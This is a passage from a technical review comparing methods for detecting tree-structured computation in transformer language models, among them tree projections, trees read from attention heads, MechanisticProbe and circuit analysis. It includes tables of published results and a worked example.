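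Since TreeReg trains those heads to encode parser trees, this mainly confirms that training worked. It doesn't show that the rest of the network is tree-like. Nandi and colleagues also recovered trees from the same heads in other layers. The F1 on news text peaked around layer 12, where they had applied the loss, and was close to random in layer 1 and again by layer 16.

Tree projections use the final layer's vectors, so by that measure the TreeReg model may be no more tree-like than the ordinary one. Its higher SCIN doesn't show that it is more tree-like, because perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily independent. The experiments show that TreeReg improves generalization, but they can't show that greater tree-likeness is the reason until someone computes SCI for both models.

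### Syntactic information or tree-likeness

A more basic confound is that the parser's trees contain information about English. To turn *The dog that can swim has barked* into a question, a model has to find the end of the subject, which the parser's tree marks. A model could learn to detect such boundaries from TreeReg and use them without giving phrases context-independent vectors. Nandi and colleagues found that parses for 1% of the training text were enough to improve SyntaxGym scores.

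A control version of the 16-layer model, trained on randomly generated trees, scored 71.8 on SyntaxGym, almost the same as the ordinary model's 71.9, so the gain on SyntaxGym depends on having the right trees. The control's BLiMP score still rose by 1.2 points, nearly half the gain from real trees.

The random-tree control rules out the possibility that any pressure on the hidden states would have raised SyntaxGym scores equally. It doesn't separate the effect of syntactic information from that of tree-likeness, because random trees remove both. The model can't learn to follow random trees on new sentences, because nothing in a sentence's words predicts its tree.

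Trees that are wrong but predictable would be a better control. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve et al., 2025) tested such trees in models that write brackets. On SyntaxGym's test suites, a model trained on words alone scored 64.1. Binary trees from a parser raised the score to 78.1, but trees that always branch left lowered it to 54.2, and trees that always branch right lowered it to 42.5. A model can easily learn to write right-branching brackets, yet doing so made its syntax much worse, so having a tree isn't enough to help.

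The opposite approach keeps the syntactic information fixed and varies how strictly the model has to compose phrases. Wang and colleagues compared two models trained on the same bracketed text. One used ordinary attention, and the other used attention masks that bring it closer to a tree-structured network. With these masks, the vector at a phrase's closing bracket depends directly only on the phrase's parts, which are then hidden from later words.

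| Parameters | Attention | BLiMP | SyntaxGym suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Ordinary | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| 100 million | Masked | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| 500 million | Ordinary | 83.7 | 80.7 |
| 500 million | Masked | 83.3 | 79.6 |

The masks helped in only one of the four comparisons, and they made summaries worse at both sizes. For comparison, models trained without brackets scored 70.8 and 72.3 on BLiMP. Most of the benefit on BLiMP therefore seems to come from the information in the trees, not from forcing the model to compose phrases. But the models with ordinary attention may have become tree-like without being forced to, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure.

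Researchers could run a similar comparison with TreeReg by training a second version in which the same heads predict the parser's splits through a small classifier, without requiring perpendicular states. They would then measure SCI and generalization in both versions. If both generalize equally well but only one has lower SCI for its constituents, syntactic information explains the generalization better than tree-like computation does. They could also apply TreeReg to trees recovered from an ordinary model by minimizing SCI, so that no information comes from a parser.

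Making a model less tree-like would also be informative. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a loss that adds up the attention between grammatically related words and rewards or penalizes it, depending on the sign of the loss's weight. A loss that raised the SCI of constituents while leaving syntactic information intact could test whether models need tree-like computation to generalize.

### Hierarchy without a parser

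Another way to avoid the confound is to give a model a bias towards hierarchy that contains no information about English. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained small models first on strings of matched brackets, then on 10 million words of text similar to what children hear. They compared these with models whose attention they trained to follow parser trees. The parser-trained models did best on BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar.

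The differences were smaller and less consistent on a narrower set of constructions that children learn from little direct evidence. Parser trees helped with question formation and with reflexives such as *herself*. Bracket training helped with restrictions on where question words can come from (*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* is ungrammatical), but only when combined with a temporary bias towards nearby words. A general bias towards hierarchy may help with some constructions, but this study gives little evidence that it can replace information about the language.

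Tree Transformer, a 2019 architecture, builds constituents into attention and learns them without a parser. Each layer estimates the probability that each pair of neighbouring words belongs to the same constituent. It then multiplies the attention from one word to another by the probabilities for all the neighbouring pairs between them, so words in different constituents barely interact. The probabilities can only rise from layer to layer, so the constituents grow until they cover the sentence.

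Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a BERT-sized Tree Transformer on 51 million tokens. Its trees matched English phrases poorly. In 93% of simple sentences, the model joined a determiner to its noun before joining the noun to the verb. But when an adjective was present, it usually joined the determiner to the adjective first. It also kept only about 5% of relative clauses together.

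Ginn then fine-tuned models to detect agreement errors, with ten seeds per model. The table gives F1 for the detection task:

| Model | Familiar kinds of sentence | Only the hierarchical rule works | Much deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pretrained | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, not pretrained | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

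The differences between the architectures are small and go in both directions. The largest, 2.8 points, favours the pretrained Tree Transformer on deeply nested sentences, even though it was trained on far less text than BERT. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison or independently replicated TreeReg.

Ginn's results are stronger evidence against this architecture than against tree-likeness. The pretrained model's link probabilities were close to 50% in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. The formula gives these values when every word is equally likely to join its left or right neighbour, so the model had learned almost no preference about where constituents begin and end. By the fourth layer, it was practically an ordinary transformer. The architecture mostly limited long-distance attention in the lowest layers. Because the model barely formed constituents,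 its results can't show whether forming them would help.

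## Trees read from attention patterns, and how they differ from tree scores

The Tree Transformer builds constituents into attention, so its attention patterns are meant to form a tree. A tree score, however, depends only on the vectors a model produces, and two models with the same score may route information between words very differently. Murty and colleagues therefore describe their method as functional rather than topological. A transformer is functionally tree-like if a tree-structured network could closely reproduce its vectors, and topologically tree-like if its attention patterns form a tree.

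### Four combinations

Murty and colleagues illustrate the distinction with diagrams for *red apples are delicious*, but they give no formal definition of tree-shaped attention. A natural one is that each word draws only on words in its own constituent until a later layer joins that constituent to its neighbour. (Attention weights are always positive, so in practice "only" has to mean "almost only".) The two properties can then combine in four ways:

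| | A tree-structured network could reproduce the vectors | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| Attention forms a tree | *Red* and *apples* exchange information first, as do *are* and *delicious*, and then the two phrases combine | Impossible, according to Murty and colleagues |
| Attention doesn't form a tree | Every word attends to every other, but *red apples* has the same vector in any sentence | Every word attends to every other, and the vector for *red apples* changes with the sentence |

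The lower left case can easily arise. If *apples* puts half of its attention on *delicious*, but the value vector at *delicious* is close to zero, almost nothing passes from *delicious* to *apples*. A picture of the attention weights would then suggest a dependence that the vectors don't have.

### Tree-shaped attention with the wrong tree projection

Whether the upper right case is impossible depends on which vectors we read. It seems obviously impossible because a model that combines words along a tree ought to produce what a tree-structured network would.

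In an invented two-layer encoder, attention exactly follows tree A, ((red apples) (are delicious)). The words *red*, *apples*, *are* and *delicious* start as orthogonal unit vectors r, a, b and d. In layer 1, the encoder adds the vector for *red* to the vector for *apples*, and the vector for *are* to the vector for *delicious*. In layer 2, it adds the updated vector for *delicious* to the vector for *apples*. If a word is hidden, its vector is not added to any other.

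| | red | apples | are | delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | r | a | b | d |
| After layer 1 | r | a + r | b | d + b |
| After layer 2 | r | a + r + d + b | b | d + b |

After layer 2, *apples* holds information from the whole sentence, so its final vector and the sum for *red apples* both include information from *are delicious*. With all outside attention blocked, the SCI is 0.15 for *red apples*, 0 for *are delicious*, 0.20 for *apples are*, 0.10 for *red apples are* and 0.03 for *apples are delicious*. Exact search picks the right-branching tree (red (apples (are delicious))) because its total is 0.03, compared with 0.15 for Tree A. Greedy search returns a third tree, (red ((apples are) delicious)).

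We get a different answer if we read each phrase's vector at the word and layer where the model completes the phrase. The vector for *red apples* is then a + r, the vector for *are delicious* is d + b, and the vector for the sentence is their sum. None of these vectors contains anything from outside its phrase, and a tree-structured network that composes by adding reproduces all three exactly.

The upper right case is therefore empty if we read each phrase where it is built, but not if we add up final-layer vectors, as Murty and colleagues do. The problem is that there are more constituents than words, and each word has only one vector. Under tree A, every word belongs to a two-word phrase, so whichever word collects information from the whole sentence brings outside context into one of those phrases. A right-branching tree avoids this because *red* can collect that information without being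 part of any smaller phrase. A separate token, such as a final period, could also hold it, but the same problem occurs inside any long phrase that joins two multi-word phrases.

Real encoders aren't this tidy, and nobody knows how often they store phrases this way. A low tree score might therefore mean that the model overwrote its phrases after building them. Measuring SCI at every layer, not just the last, would check for this with little extra compute.

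### Syntax trees from attention heads

Researchers were extracting trees from attention some years before tree projections were introduced. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, studied encoders trained for translation and found that in some heads, a run of neighbouring words attends to the same token. They scored each span by how much attention followed this pattern, then used dynamic programming to find the highest-scoring tree. According to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), their trees reached an F1 of up to 32.8 for English, 43.6 for German and 44.2 for French.

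*Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method for pretrained models. Each word has an attention distribution, a list of weights over all the words in the sentence. A span's score is the average distance between the distributions of each pair of words in it, and a tree's score is the sum over its spans. The method finds the tree with the lowest score, using the same exact search as for SCI.

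But the two costs measure nearly opposite things. Suppose *red* and *apples* put all their attention on *delicious*, while *are* and *delicious* put all theirs on *apples*. The words in each pair attend identically, so *red apples* and *are delicious* both cost zero, and the method returns tree A. But SCI penalizes the phrase *red apples*, because everything its words gather comes from outside it. The method finds words with similar attention patterns, and those words may form a phrase even if the model never computes a vector for it.

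Using the attention between neighbouring spans would match topological tree-likeness more closely. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) does this by turning the attention weights between two adjacent spans into a score for splitting between them, then searching for a tree either greedily or exactly.

All these methods have to choose among heads, and most of the 144 heads in BERT's smaller version don't follow syntax. Earlier methods picked the heads whose trees best matched hand-annotated sentences, usually hundreds of them. This resembles tuning the threshold layer on parse match, but with many more options. Mareček and Rosa warn that selecting heads brings the researcher's idea of a good phrase into the result.

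Li and colleagues rank the heads without annotations, by the cost of each head's best tree. In their first version, a head that gives every word the same attention distribution ranked first, because every tree then has a cost of zero. Raw SCI has the same problem with context-free encoders. When they subtracted the distance between the two halves of each split, the top head was instead one in which each word attends only to itself. They settled on a version that also gives longer spans more weight. Some heads with no apparent link to syntax still ranked high, so they average over at least 30 heads.

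Their parser largely outperformed the earlier ones on English when no method could use annotated sentences, but it fell behind the best earlier method when that method could use them to choose a group of heads.

### Whether the model uses what the heads attend to

An attention head can follow syntax closely without affecting the output much. Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* using the smallest GPT-2 model, in which earlier work had identified four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects.

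They gave the model sentence beginnings such as *The woman by the window is*, where *amused* would suit the woman and *dusty* would suit the window. At the verb, they then forced all four heads to attend only to *window*. If the model uses these heads to identify the subject, it should now assign *dusty* a higher probability than *amused*.

A score of 1 means the model's preference is the same as after *The woman is*, and 0 means it is the same as after *The window is*. Redirecting the subject heads lowered the average score over 46 sentences from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Redirecting four random heads instead had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, gave stronger evidence that they are, since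 random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of comparisons.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered earlier in training but no longer do. Either way, a tree read from heads like these would describe where the model attends but not necessarily how it interprets the sentence. The experiment covers one small model and one construction, and it redirects attention only at the verb, so the heads could still affect other words.

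Tests of this kind are rare. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025, and found that 81% relied on observation alone.

### Recovering a known reasoning tree

Attention can also give evidence about trees of reasoning steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MechanisticProbe. The researcher supplies the correct reasoning tree for each problem, and the method tests whether that tree can be recovered from attention patterns.

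The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a model reads 16 numbers and outputs the k-th smallest. The leaves of the tree are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the answer. The second uses ProofWriter, a dataset of small logic problems. The model reads statements such as *Erin is cold* and *If someone is cold then they are rough*, mixed with irrelevant ones, and decides whether another statement is true. The third uses multiple-choice school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

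Attention in a large model consists of millions of weights per problem, so MechanisticProbe discards most of them:

1. It keeps only the attention from the last token, where the model produces its answer.
2. It averages over all the heads in each layer.
3. For text, it combines the weights for all the words in a statement, so that each statement has one number per layer.

Keeping the last token also avoids a problem with tracing attention through all the layers. In a left-to-right model, every word can attend to the first one. If it always gives the first word at least a share ε of its attention, then after L layers at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L of what any word has accumulated comes from the first word. With ε at 0.05 and 32 layers, that is 81%, whatever the model is doing. (The calculation counts only attention. It leaves out the path by which each word keeps its own vector from layer to layer.)

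Two nearest-neighbour classifiers then use the remaining numbers. The first predicts whether the tree includes a given statement, and the second predicts the height of each included statement. Both label a statement by finding the most similar attention patterns in other problems. They have no parameters to train, which limits how much of the task they could learn by themselves.

Finally, Hou and colleagues compare each F1 with the F1 for a randomly initialized model:

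score = (F1 − F1 of random model) / (1 − F1 of random model).

For the 8th smallest number, the first classifier has an F1 of 0.893 on the fine-tuned model and 0.497 on the random one. The selection score is the difference, 0.396, divided by the largest possible difference, 0.503, which gives 0.79. Published tree scores lack this comparison with an untrained model.

The table gives both scores out of 100. The GPT-2 rows cover k from 2 to 8. The "depth" of an ARC question is the depth of its tree.

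| Model and task | Accuracy | Selection score | Height score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, k-th smallest, before fine-tuning | 0% | 5.9–25.9 | under 1–20.7 |
| GPT-2, k-th smallest, fine-tuned | 91.3–99.4% | 76.6–93.7 | 88.2–98.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1% | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1% | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 100% | 48.1 | 96.2 |
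| Fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100% | 17.3 | 94.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, ARC, depth 1 | 56.3% | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, ARC, depth 2 | 55.4% | 96.5 | 53.4 |

Fine-tuning clearly changed where GPT-2 attends. Selection scores were high from the first few layers, while height scores became high only around layer 10 of 12. Hou and colleagues conclude that the model first finds the k smallest numbers and then picks the answer from them.

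The selection result supports this reading better than the height result does, because the only number above height 0 in this task is the answer. A model that is about to output a number from the list will probably attend to that number in its last layers, however it found that number.

The LLaMA results are harder to interpret. With 24 statements, the fine-tuned model is right every time, but its selection score is only 17.3. It must be using the relevant statements, so the information about which ones are relevant must be somewhere other than the averaged attention from the last token. On ARC, selection is nearly perfect, but the model gets only a little over half the answers right. A low selection score is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning from the right statements, and a high score doesn't mean it reasons well.

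The height scores on ProofWriter may partly reflect the difference between facts and rules rather than reasoning. In the example above, the fact about Erin has height 0 and the rule has height 1, so a classifier could get the heights right just by telling facts from rules. A trained model probably attends to the two differently whether or not it reasons. The random baseline doesn't remove this effect, because an untrained model hasn't learned the difference. When the problem contains only two statements, even the random model's attention gives an F1 of 100. The score is then 0/0, but the paper reports it as 100.

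### Heights are enough only for simple trees

MechanisticProbe can recover a tree from heights because all its reasoning trees have just one node at each height above zero. Each step builds on the one before, so the order of the steps determines the tree.

For trees in general, the heights of the nodes don't determine which nodes combine. In ((red apples) (are delicious)), both phrases have height 1 and all four words have height 0. The heights would be the same if *red* combined with *are* and *apples* with *delicious*. Extending the method to branching trees would require a classifier that predicts which nodes combine, and Hou and colleagues leave such trees to future work.

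Even for chains of steps, the supplied tree may not be the only correct one. A model could merge *reverse* and *shift* before applying them to a list. Similarly, if a problem adds the rule *If someone is rough then they are white* and asks whether Erin is white, a model could merge the two rules before applying them to her. The annotation contains only the step-by-step tree, so this model would get a low score even though its reasoning is sound. Hou and colleagues therefore kept only ProofWriter problems of depth 0 or 1, which are about 70% of the data.

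### Links to accuracy

Hou and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the model uses the attention they measured. The first comes from removing heads in the fine-tuned GPT-2 models. Some heads attend to numbers of a particular rank, and others to particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference.

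This result is more positive than Timkey and Linzen's, perhaps because a model fine-tuned on one narrow task has fewer other ways to reach the answer. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to use the numbers' sizes. The experiment shows that heads sensitive to size matter, but a model that sorted the whole list would pass the same test without following the supplied tree.

The second kind of evidence is a correlation between LLaMA's accuracy and the two scores. Hou and colleagues computed all three on 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score. When the researchers negated an irrelevant statement in each problem, accuracy fell by about 10 points in samples with a height score below 0.7 and rose by about 4 points in samples with a high score.

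The number of statements could explain some of the correlation, since accuracy and height scores both tend to be lower for problems with more statements. It probably can't explain all of it, because the selection score falls much more steeply than height scores as the number of statements grows, but predicts accuracy less well. Computing the correlation separately for each number of statements (4, 8, 12 and so on) would settle how much it explains.

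### A transformer that climbs a tree

Researchers can sometimes go beyond scores and work out the algorithm a model uses. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small left-to-right model that finds paths through trees. The input lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree, followed by a goal node and the root, and the model has to output the path from the root to the goal. The model has six layers with one attention head each, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

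The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is root → 3 → 12 → 7, and 7 is the goal.

1. In layer 1, each edge's two nodes come together at one position, and the last position receives the goal, 7.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that leads to 7 and copies its starting node, 12.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that leads to 12 and copies 3.
4. In layer 4, it reaches the root, so the model can tell that the first step is 3.

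The model climbs one level per layer after the first, so it can cover five edges in six layers. On longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins them at the last position. If that isn't enough, it favours non-leaf children of the current node.

Attention patterns suggested this account, and Brinkmann and colleagues tested it by causal scrubbing. If the output of the head in layer 3 encodes only the node two edges above the goal, swapping that output between any two trees that share the node should not affect performance. They made the corresponding swap for each layer's head, and the model kept nearly 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. In a separate test, they replaced the vectors at the storage positions. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges,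 very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones, as the account predicts.

This is much stronger evidence than a probing score, because each swap tests a specific claim about what a head does. But it required a simple model, in which the researchers could read each step directly from the attention because each layer had one head that put nearly all of its weight on one token. They examined only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, and they don't claim that large language models solve such problems the same way.

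The example also shows a limit of tree projections. SCI compares only runs of neighbouring tokens, but the edges on a path can be scattered across the input. No binary tree over the edge list would have the path as a constituent unless the path's edges were adjacent. So although this model follows a tree almost perfectly, we would learn next to nothing about that from its tree score. The last position's attention doesn't form a tree either, since it traces only a single branch from layer to layer.

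### Larger models

Work on larger models has mostly examined attention while the model writes out its reasoning, and it does not recover trees. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It starts with a supplied reasoning tree and measures how strongly a model attends to the earlier steps that a given step depends on, taking the highest attention weight over all heads and token pairs. MechanisticProbe's average can hide a single important head, but a maximum can be high for almost any earlier step, because some head in a model with hundreds of them may attend strongly to it.

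Averaging attention over heads can hide differences between them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) plots the attention of individual heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a ProofWriter problem. In some heads, each token attends almost entirely to itself, while others link a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examines smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and finds heads whose attention moves along the written reasoning as the model produces its answer. It also warns that a passage can receive a lot of total attention just because it is long. The same bias could affect any comparison between long and short steps.

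Researchers can also build trees from the text a model writes, without using attention. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts long written reasoning into trees that show where the model explored alternatives or went back to an earlier step. These trees describe the written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

None of these studies decodes a complete tree from attention alone. The evidence on syntax in recent models is even more limited. Graichen and colleagues found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in their review.

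### Choosing a method

| | Tree projection | Trees from attention heads | MechanisticProbe | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Nothing, or reference trees to tune the threshold | A choice of heads, often made with annotated sentences | The correct reasoning tree | A hypothesis about each component |
| What the tree covers | Phrases | Phrases | Steps of reasoning | Whatever the task involves |
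| What a good result supports | Phrases in the tree depend less on context than other spans do | Some heads group words into phrases | Attention contains information about the steps | The model uses the proposed algorithm |
| How it can mislead | The model may build phrases and then overwrite them | The model may not use those heads | The classifiers may detect something else, such as the type of statement | The account may hold only for the inputs tested |

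Of these methods, only tree projections directly test whether a model processes phrases independently of their surroundings, though they work better for encoders than for left-to-right models.

Attention heads are an easy place to start when testing whether a model tracks a particular grammatical relation. The next step should be to redirect or remove the heads that seem to track it, with random heads as a control. Probing the hidden states is better for finding where in the network a syntax tree forms. *Derivational Probing* (2025), for example, follows individual parts of the tree from layer to layer.

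MechanisticProbe suits problems that have one correct sequence of steps. Its results are more convincing when nodes at different heights look alike as text, as numbers do, because the classifiers then can't rely on differences in wording. Researchers should check individual heads and other positions before concluding from a low score that the model is guessing.

Only interventions can show how the model reaches its answer. The other methods can suggest what to test, including when they disagree. If attention in the middle layers follows a tree but the final-layer SCI of its phrases is high, the model may be storing the sentence in one of its words, as in the two-layer example. Swapping the middle-layer vector for *red apples* with the vector for the same phrase in another sentence would test this. If the model composes along that tree, its output should barely change.
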